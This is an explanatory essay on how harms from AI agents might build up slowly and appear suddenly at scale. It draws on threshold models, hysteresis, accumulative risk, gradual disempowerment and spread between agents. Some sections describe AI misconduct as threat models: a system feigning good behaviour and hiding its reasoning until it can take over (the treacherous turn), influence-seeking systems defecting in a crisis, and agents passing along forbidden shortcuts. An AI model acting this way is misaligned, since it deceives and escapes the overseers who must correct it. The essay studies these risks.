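# How harms from AI agents can build up slowly and appear suddenly at scale

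## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, sending emails or moving money, with little or no human direction between steps. Some researchers argue that harm from such agents could build up through many small interactions, each tolerable, and then appear abruptly once the agents are numerous, connected to one another or heavily used. Other researchers expect catastrophe, if it comes, to arrive in one large event without a slow build-up. A third possibility is that the harm grows smoothly and people notice it late.

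### The four steps

The argument for a slow build-up and a sudden appearance goes like this:

1. A single interaction with an agent causes little or no visible harm.
2. The effects of many interactions add up, or feed on each other.
3. Developers test agents at small scale.
4. The harm therefore becomes plain only after wide deployment.

Chatbots, which are simpler than agents, provide an example of the first two steps. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no content rule, so a reviewer checking the answers one at a time would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers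 more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider others. Li and colleagues do not claim that every system behaves this way, and they note that repetition often helps people, for instance when they are learning.

Agents can affect each other as well as their users. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with an invented disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a company that manages internet traffic, and its customers' agents respond by starting up servers at rival cloud firms. Agents at those firms treat the surge of requests as a possible attack and lock new customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand spikes, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. An engineer could dispute any part of this story, but it shows how step two could work even if no agent malfunctions and each does what its owner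 wanted.

Some research supports step three. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of simulated financial agents, notes in its review of earlier work that interactions among agents can produce failures that do not show up when developers test each agent alone. Yet in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva found that most safety evaluations still took place inside individual laboratories, and that no framework required or enabled companies to test their agents against one another's. This matters for step four because, the essay suggests, people may be able to contain odd group behaviour among a few agents doing separate tasks, but find it much harder across many interacting systems.

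The argument is weakest at step two, because "add up" and "feed on each other" are very different claims. If the effects only add up, harm may rise in a straight line, and only its discovery is sudden. A jump in the harm itself needs another mechanism, usually one by which harm produces further harm. In early 2026, there was little evidence of this at the level of whole societies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of agents' tools from the UK AI Security Institute, described the structural risks of mass deployment, such as cascades of agent actions that destabilise a critical sector, as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised.

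*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists sudden catastrophe and slow erosion as two kinds of risk to society. Its example of a catastrophe is a mistake in an AI-run power grid that blacks out a country, and its example of erosion is growing political polarization on social media. In the four-step argument, the two are parts of a single process, and erosion comes first.

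### Agents, and three meanings of scale

An agent differs from an ordinary language model mostly in its tools, which let it send an email, for example, as well as draft one. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something. Measured by downloads, tools that let an agent change something rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. So a growing share of mistakes can affect a file or a bank account instead of staying on a screen. Many agents also run on the same few underlying models, and a flaw in one reaches every agent that runs on it.

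"At scale" can mean at least three things in this debate, and writers often slide between them.

The most common meaning is the number of queries, or how many times people or programs call on a model. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from dozens of companies, handled 209 billion requests from December 2025 through November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). That is roughly 570 million a day, a small part of the total. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Its maker, OpenAI, had grown to more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

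Most of those messages come from people chatting, but agents have much longer exchanges with models. On OpenRouter, exchanges with agents averaged 112 turns in October 2026, compared with 6 for humans. A single agent task can therefore involve a hundred turns, and something could go wrong at each one.

Scale can also mean the number of agents running at once. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for some 90 years, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The run produced a proof, which OpenAI published in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a formal version written for the proof checker Lean. One agent working for years could generate the same number of queries, but it would have no other agents to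 copy, mislead or help.

Connections between agents can grow much faster than the number of agents, since ten agents form 45 possible pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. Actual connections are far fewer. Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened to AI agents in early 2026, gives some idea of the gap. It reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February, a figure repeated in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), but these are only accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted the agents that commented or received comments each day and found that the number rose from 19 to a little over 23,000.

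Agents in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) had only about 4.2 connections on average, but a typical path between two agents took 3.4 steps. Something could spread quickly through a network like this, although the study's figures imply a sample of fewer than 400 agents.

Outside such forums the links are still sparse. The Agent2Agent Protocol is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other, hand over tasks and return results. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1* (Davis, 2026) reports that, in a survey released on 4 December, about one in 750 of the million most popular websites published information to help agents find and use what the site offers. AI agents already operate at very large scale by the first two measures, but the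 open web has barely begun to develop the links that matter most for one agent's behaviour spreading to another.

### Thresholds, feedback and tipping points

Motorway traffic shows how the technical terms fit together. When one driver taps the brake, the driver behind brakes slightly harder to be safe, and the next one harder still. This is a feedback loop, a process whose result strengthens or weakens its own cause. On a quiet road, the gaps between cars absorb the braking within a few seconds. As traffic thickens, the gaps shrink. At some density, say 30 cars per kilometre of lane (an invented figure), a single tap grows as it travels backwards until cars stop completely, causing a jam without any accident or roadworks.

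Thirty cars per kilometre is a threshold, meaning a value of some quantity at which the outcome changes in kind or starts to change much faster. It is also a tipping point, which is a threshold past which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. Many thresholds are not tipping points. If a toll booth on the same motorway can serve 20 cars a minute, a queue starts to grow when 21 arrive each minute. That is a change in kind, but once arrivals drop to 19 a minute, the queue drains and the road goes back to how it was.

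Cars leave the front of the jam slowly while others join at the back, so it may last until density has fallen to 20 cars per kilometre, well below the 30 at which it formed. Scientists call this hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state when the pressure that changed it goes away. Between 20 and 30 cars per kilometre the road is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions, flowing and jammed. At 25 cars per kilometre, for example, traffic could be in either state, depending on its history.

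If a harmful change caused by AI agents has hysteresis, it starts at one level of use but reverses only at a lower one. An operator who notices trouble and goes back to last month's level of use may then find that the harm continues.

### Three curves that look sudden

Suppose a regulator hears about agent incidents only once there are 100 in a month. Agents cause 10 incidents in the first month, and the monthly count rises by 10 after that. The regulator hears nothing for nine months, and in the tenth there is a scandal. Incidents grew steadily the whole time, and the jump came from the regulator's reporting threshold. With a threshold of 50, the scandal would have broken in the fifth month.

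Exponential growth looks more dramatic. Take incidents that start at 1 and double every month. In the eleventh month there are 1,024, which is more than the 1,023 of all the earlier months together. The reason is a piece of school algebra:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

Each month has exactly one more incident than all earlier months combined. This was already true in month six, which had 32 incidents against an earlier total of 31, and it is still true in month eleven. Someone who first looks in month eleven sees what looks like a sudden jump, but the growth rate never changed. Anyone who had the first four figures (1, 2, 4, 8) and assumed the doubling would continue could have predicted the eleventh.

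AI use has recently grown in roughly this way. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in the first week of December 2025, and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. That is a doubling about every nine weeks. If growth had been perfectly exponential at that rate, the last eight weeks would have accounted for a little under half of the year's total, and OpenRouter reports that they accounted for nearly half. Tokens measure use, not harm, but if a fixed share of that use goes wrong, incidents will grow at the same rate even if no agent gets worse.

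When there is a true tipping point, early figures can point in the wrong direction. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model of rogue agents that break into computers to launch more agents. When each agent works alone, the population grows or shrinks exponentially depending on how capable the individual agents are, whatever its starting size. When the agents collaborate, a population below a critical size dies out, while a larger one takes off even if its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this pattern in animals the strong Allee effect. A tester who released small groups of these collaborating agents in a sealed environment would see them dwindle every time, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that larger groups would dwindle too. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast.

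Real data may not fit neatly into these three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause disaster, argues that a steep rise in harm need not involve any mathematical break. When several factors change together, harm can follow a smooth S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. From far enough away, the steep part looks just like a tipping point. The difference shows when the pressure eases, because a system on a plain S-curve returns along the same path.

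### The rival explanations

Researchers have three main explanations for a sudden jump in harm. One is accumulative risk, in which small harms wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes collapse. Another is critical mass, the number or share of agents above which a behaviour or population sustains or spreads itself. The third and most ordinary is a steady failure rate that is too low to show up in testing but becomes visible when queries run into the billions. All three contrast with decisive risk, the view that catastrophe would come from one abrupt, large event, usually caused by a very capable AI system.

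Failures per million queries can help distinguish a steady failure rate from a population of agents that has passed its critical mass. If the failure rate is steady, that number stays flat while total failures climb. Reducing the number of queries is another test. Halving them should roughly halve the failures that come from a steady rate, whereas a population of agents past its critical mass could keep growing after the operator cuts back.

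The explanations also differ on whether small tests can reveal the problem. Enough repeated queries to a single agent will eventually reveal a rare failure. But if the problem appears only above a threshold of a thousand agents, trials with groups of ten could miss it however often they are repeated, unless the testers also measure how behaviour changes as the groups grow. The explanations differ too on whether warning signs would come first. A society that is losing its resilience should recover more slowly from ordinary shocks, and someone could measure that slowdown, but a decisive event might come without warning.

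## Slow erosion or a single decisive event

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control of the world's computers. Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that an existential catastrophe could also develop from harms that are far from catastrophic on their own. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover.

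### How small harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh calls her alternative the accumulative hypothesis, in which lower-severity disruptions build up "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The small harms can lead to catastrophe without adding up to one by themselves, if they use up society's capacity to absorb shocks.

A hypothetical hospital has 100 spare beds and loses ten of them every year. At the end of each year, a coach crash brings in 30 patients. For seven years every patient gets a bed, so anyone who looked only at whether patients got beds would see no change. In the eighth year only 20 spare beds remain, and ten patients don't get one, although the crash was no worse than the earlier ones.

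Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to follow a disturbance through four stages. It starts small, for example as a software bug in one AI model. The fault then spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Next it grows, either because each system builds on the flawed output of the one before or through a feedback loop. Finally, the whole system crosses a critical threshold and changes abruptly, which she compares to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

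She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, each of which has its own loops. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt, so inequality widens. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Military uses of AI change which technologies a country develops and how it deals with its rivals.

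Disturbances also pass between the three. Economic upheaval changes politics, political decisions about funding and regulation steer what AI companies build, and military priorities influence both. The paper describes these links in less detail than the loops, though they matter a great deal to the argument. For instance, a government can usually calm a banking panic by promising to protect deposits, but only if people trust the promise. If years of fake news have destroyed that trust, a political problem has made an economic one much harder to fix. Kasirzadeh argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as damage spreads, so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce the existing trouble, which is why a modest trigger could be enough.

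*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers by other researchers, uses nearly the same definition of gradual loss of control, describing it as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents instead of one.

### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

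By 2040, AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Convincing fakes have polluted the news so badly that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to link the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one.

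Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised. Protests and riots follow, and distrust caused by fakes makes it harder to restore order. Previously minor errors in AI systems become serious in the turmoil, and failures spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and recovery may no longer be possible.

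The story shows clearly how one failure makes the next harder to repair. It is a less convincing example of a modest trigger, since an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. People would also notice earlier harms such as the loss of 40% of jobs, unlike the frog in Kasirzadeh's analogy, which supposedly fails to notice its water slowly coming to the boil. The scenario supports a narrower claim, that a weakened society would recover from a great shock more slowly, or not at all.

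She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that it becomes permanent, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

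### Losing influence without a collapse

Harm could also accumulate without a crash at the end. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to hold and spread ideas. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

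States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and citizens tend to have less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have similarly weak reasons to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people whom the economy no longer needs could lose political power too, even if the state steps in to protect them. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Meanwhile, the AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying. This account of how trouble passes between parts of society is much more specific than the one in Kasirzadeh's paper.

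"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but make a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. In the absolute kind, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. The relative kind could pass unnoticed for years because GDP would be rising.

This account doesn't require a trigger, so it is a poor fit for the claim that harm appears suddenly. The one exception is a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, in which automation advances steadily while wages first rise and then collapse, well before machines can do every task. A worker who watched only their own pay would see it rise until quite late. The argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. If people keep an advantage in enough important jobs, companies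 and governments will still need them and will still be under pressure to treat them well.

### Why slow harm is hard to see

Li and colleagues think people may fail to notice and stop harm that builds up slowly, for a systematic reason they call trajectory neglect. People underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Li and colleagues trace this neglect to problems of salience, attribution and measurement.

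Salience is the simplest of these. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer from a chatbot and show it to a colleague, but a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement does not appear in any single answer.

Harm is hard to attribute to an AI system because people's circumstances also affect their wellbeing. If someone becomes lonelier while using an AI companion, the companion may have caused the loneliness, the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or both. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues that ran into this problem. The assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to participants' wellbeing. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, the trial could not show whether heavy use was a cause or a symptom.

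Gradual harm is hard to measure even when its cause is clear. A researcher can test a single answer with only a rule for what counts as a bad one, but to test the effect of a year's use, they must decide which change in a person's life counts as harm, what to compare it with and how long to wait. An average can also hide harm to one group when others benefit.

Researchers also cannot rely on counting small failures, because events that are harmless individually can combine to cause harm. A person might give an assistant their employer's name for one task, their medication for another and the details of a quarrel for a third. Each detail reveals little until the assistant combines it with the others.

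Li and colleagues rightly say that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the harm exists. Agents may be easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because their actions are often logged, but logs don't show what would have happened without the agent.

### The case for a single event

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts the same definition. It is strict enough to exclude a war that kills millions if humanity eventually recovers. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord adds that he means "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This addition is a choice of definition, so it cannot show that slow catastrophes are less likely. Ord himself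 has described climate change as a gradual process made up of the small effects of everyone's choices.

The high bar does help the decisive view in another way. Slow harm gives people time to respond, and it would have to defeat all their attempts to recover in order to destroy humanity's potential. A very capable system that acted quickly would face far fewer attempts. Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism fairly, using the thought experiment of a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system acquires computers to make more paperclips, the computers make it more capable, and it uses the added capability to acquire more computers. Nothing limits this system in the way that hunger limits predators that eat too much of their prey.

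In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explains why developers might fail to notice that an AI system is dangerous, in a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers would not approve of. While it is weak, they can switch it off or retrain it, so the best way to reach the goal is to behave well and keep running. As it gets smarter, it understands better what the developers want to see, and its behaviour improves. The developers notice that each more capable version also seems safer, and reasonably give it more freedom. Once it is strong enough that nobody could stop it, it has no more reason to cooperate, and it acts on the goal it has had all along.

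If Bostrom is right, years of safe operation prove very little, because a dangerous system waiting for its chance would behave like a safe one. Reading the system's internal reasoning might not settle the matter either, since a system that expected this could disguise its reasoning. The treacherous turn is therefore a serious warning but difficult to disprove, because almost no record of good behaviour could count against it. The best reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so some should be inclined to deceive before they are good at it, and developers should catch a few of these. The case for a single decisive event is strongest if AI passes through that stage very fast, or if developers catch these early systems and train away only the signs of deception.

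### A slow build-up with an abrupt end

The two views can also describe different parts of the same disaster. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes such a disaster in two parts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the usual picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong.

Slow erosion comes from AI's skill at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, so a system rewarded for fewer reports may learn to suppress complaints. For a while people notice such problems and fix them. As society grows more complicated, they need AI to fix them, and those systems also pursue easily measured goals. Human control fades while people get richer for a time, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

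The abrupt failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Christiano argues that training could produce these by accident, since performing well in training helps such a system gain influence. In his scenario, these systems first gain influence by being useful. A few fail spectacularly, as when an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, but society copes. Eventually so much depends on automation that society could not recover if many systems failed together.

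At that point, each influence-seeking system has more to gain from being in a strong position after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate with human institutions. The systems do not need to conspire, because the same change in incentives affects them all at once. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible. In what he calls correlated automation failure, a few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it bigger, and other systems then fail as they meet conditions unlike anything in their training.

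People might see the danger at this late stage and still be unable to retreat. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". Humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system could stop them from reversing course. This resembles hysteresis, because retracing the steps that led to dependence would not undo it.

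Bales concludes that a gradual build-up of AI harms would make a takeover more likely. If power had become concentrated, AI systems working for the powerful would already hold much of it. If institutions had weakened, people would be slower to notice a takeover attempt and agree on a response. An AI system could then take over with less capability and a weaker drive to gain power than it would need today.

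Signs of erosion would support the accumulative view, but they wouldn't rule out a decisive event, because erosion would also make such an event more likely.

### What early harm should look like

Suppose an insurer covers damage caused by AI agents and has ten years of claims records. What should those records look like under each view?

Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the severity of disruption should rise over time with partial recoveries along the way, as it does in her own chart. Claims should also begin to affect each other, so that an outage at a bank, for example, leads to claims from shops and hospitals.

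The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh accepts much of Kasirzadeh's argument but would not count on a visible rise in harm before a crisis. In a commentary titled *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, she uses financial crises as her model. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did not lead to failures and regulators had no reason to act. The system stayed robust until reserves fell too low, then suddenly became fragile. An insurer watching a system like this might see flat claims right up to the crisis.

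If an AI system is preparing a treacherous turn, insurance claims could fall year after year, because more capable versions behave better. In Christiano's scenario, the insurer would see scattered small claims, and engineers would quickly fix the problems behind them. He points out that a society good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the insurer might see no claims at all, because people don't file claims for losing influence.

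So a count of incidents is a poor way to choose between these views. A rising count fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but the count would also rise if people used agents more. It could fall because agents are becoming safer or because a dangerous agent is waiting to act.

Vredenburgh suggests measuring fragility directly. Since the financial crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might estimate how long a hospital could run if its agents stopped working tomorrow. She acknowledges that methods for measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI still need a lot of work.

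### Whether repair can keep up

The accumulative hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh does not say where any of them lies. She leaves that to future work, which she thinks should draw on historical precedent, expert judgement and regular monitoring. Without these figures, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever society absorbs a shock, a defender can say that the threshold must be further away.

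She anticipates a related objection, that accumulating harms are too complex to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is real, but that a model that accounts for it can guide monitoring better than a simple story about paperclips. She also calls for computer simulations to test the idea. Her argument is a good reason to do the research, but the hypothesis still needs a prediction that could turn out false. For example, researchers could predict that recovery from outages in a particular sector will take longer each year as agents take over more of the work.

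A more basic objection is that societies repair themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in their scenarios barely resist as disaster approaches. By contrast, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Disempowerment is also unlikely to spread evenly across the world, because the European Union's worker protections may soften the effects of job losses and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

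Some of this criticism is unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose chart includes partial recoveries and who asks at what point balancing feedback would fail to contain the damage. The example of the machine-breakers is also less reassuring than it looks, because it shows that people resist but not that resistance works. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, as Jedlička accepts, and the machines spread anyway.

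Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that insists on human workers and officials may fall behind one that does not, and that an AI-equipped police force may be able to stop protests before they grow. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a country would lose by keeping humans in these jobs. Others could follow a cautious country's example if it loses only a little growth, but few will if doing so means risking defeat in a war.

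The hospital from earlier loses ten beds a year, and if its managers reopen ten a year, the losses don't accumulate. But suppose they can reopen only a tenth as many beds as they have spare, because recruiting and training new staff requires existing staff with free time. With 100 spare beds, they reopen ten, lose ten and hold steady. If a bad winter leaves them with 90, they reopen nine and lose ten, and the next year they reopen slightly fewer. They have about 80 spare beds after seven years and about 62 after fourteen, and they run out in the twenty-fifth year. If they had started with 110, they would have gained beds every year.

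One hundred beds is a tipping point, and it exists because the losses damage the hospital's ability to repair itself. The accumulative view needs something similar to be true of society. Bales offers four reasons to think it could be:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which makes it harder for governments to function.
- Responding to one AI harm uses up money and staff that could have gone to another, as Covid did in British hospitals. A long series of disasters can also leave people too tired to respond well.
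- Wealthy people can buy their way out of many harms, for example by using private hospitals, and so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to.
- Disinformation could make it hard to agree on what the problem is.

These mechanisms are plausible and do not depend on superintelligence. Bales assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. But he says he is deliberately focusing on how things could go badly. For example, he notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, then sets that possibility aside. He shows that damage could build up faster than people can repair it, but does not estimate how likely that is.

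Jedlička concedes that it would be survivorship bias to assume the next society will correct course in time just because past ones often did. He also thinks a long, quiet decline could end in a sudden revolt or revolution. If so, the resistance he expects to interrupt gradual disempowerment might itself be the abrupt event.

Even if the damage is real, it remains hard to attribute to AI. In the 2040 scenario, automation destroys jobs, but political opposition to higher taxes keeps basic incomes too low to help, and rivalry between the two blocs disrupts trade. If such a society collapsed, historians could argue for decades about how much AI contributed. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares the problem to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. A society can rebuild its reserves through precautions such as stress tests and backup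 systems without first agreeing on who used them up. But laws that make a particular company pay for harm or change its product usually require someone to show that the product was at fault.

### Waiting for an accident, or judging one release at a time

The choice between the two views affects what governments can sensibly wait for. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe ways humanity might survive powerful AI, including one in which AI runs into technical limits and stops improving. In a response to their article, Vredenburgh points out that this would not remove accumulative risk, because companies could keep installing existing systems in more institutions.

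In one scenario, a serious accident frightens the public into supporting a ban, as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear energy. Vredenburgh finds this believable for decisive risks but less so for accumulative ones, where the system may withstand every shock until it is already close to collapse. Relying on an accident is also morally dubious, because a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful disaster would be using its victims as a means to help others. The disaster would also have to be bad enough to win support for a ban without being so bad that nobody recovered.

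Governments could instead act early by following the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But Vredenburgh argues that the principle does not specify how many decisions to consider together. A cautious regulator who assessed each release of a slightly better AI system separately would approve it, because it adds very little risk and offers real benefits. Yet all the releases together might carry a risk that no cautious regulator would accept.

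This also applies to decisive risk. If a thousand releases each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, but a regulator who judged each release separately might approve them all. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change.

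## Why interacting agents might have a critical mass

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

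Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Someone still breaks the window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. This second crowd has a critical mass of two. If any other person joined in, even by accident, the remaining 98 would follow.

The two crowds differ in only one of their 100 people, and the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet Granovetter joked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Interviewing the people one by one would reveal almost no difference between the crowds. A developer who tests AI agents individually could likewise miss a large difference in how they behave as a group.

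The result doesn't depend on these artificially neat crowds. Granovetter also gave his 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied their spread. As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Below that point, the riot runs out of people whose thresholds are low enough to keep it going. With slightly more variation, there are enough of them for the riot to keep growing until almost everyone has joined.

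Chance also affects how large a riot becomes. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of the crowds will have at most one rioter, while others from the same city could have a large riot.

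People don't follow thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the simulation of the bell-curve crowd at its critical spread, but let people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the riots had reached nearly everyone when thresholds were exact, and the rest had failed. With occasional mistakes, riots in crowds of 100 reached everyone within about 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and got the stalled riot going again. Crowds of 1,000 took only about ten steps, while crowds of ten stayed unpredictable.

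This version is probably closer to how AI agents behave, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If so, small test groups could stall in conditions where a large population would tip. Agents that run on the same model may also have very similar thresholds. In Granovetter's model, similar thresholds make a behavior hard to start but very fast to spread. If every agent waits for five others, nothing happens until five agents act, and then all the rest join at once.

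Copying is only one way for agents to affect each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete or check each other. Any of these failures can happen with only two agents, so much of the risk from interacting agents doesn't depend on a critical mass.

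Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely, and two of them are directly relevant to critical mass. Network effects occur when a small change to some agents, or to the links between them, changes what the whole group does, as in Granovetter's square. Emergent agency occurs when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.

### Spread from one agent to the next

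People in a square can see the whole crowd, but an AI agent is more likely to pick up a behaviour from the few agents whose messages or files it reads. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the reproduction number, R, which for a disease is the average number of people each infected person infects.

At the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, applied this idea to agents that copy an unsafe plan from one another. When all the agents are alike, their formula is:

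R = (agents reached before someone or something stops the spreader) × (chance that each one adopts the plan)

Suppose each affected agent reaches four others, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting the plan, so R is 0.8. If 100 agents start with the plan, they pass it to 80 more, who pass it to 64, and the chain dies out. A chain that starts with one agent affects 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first.

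If the operator connects the agents more closely, so that each affected agent reaches six others instead of four, R rises to 1.2 and each generation is a fifth larger than the one before. The original 100 agents lead to about 620 in the tenth generation and about 3,800 in the twentieth. The individual agents are no worse than before, but the added connections have taken the population past a threshold of five contacts per agent.

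An observant operator might see this threshold coming, because outbreaks grow noticeably before they become self-sustaining. The average chain involves 2 agents when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A single trial can still mislead above the threshold. In the example with six contacts, about 63% of the chains that start with one agent die out by chance.

Wu and colleagues point out that an unsafe plan can spread easily even if agents rarely come up with one. An agent might almost never think of a forbidden shortcut, yet usually follow one that another agent passes on as work in progress. Making agents half as likely to invent shortcuts would halve the number of outbreaks, but it would not change R or make each outbreak smaller. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many contacts agents have or how quickly they recover, so they do not give a value of R for any real system.

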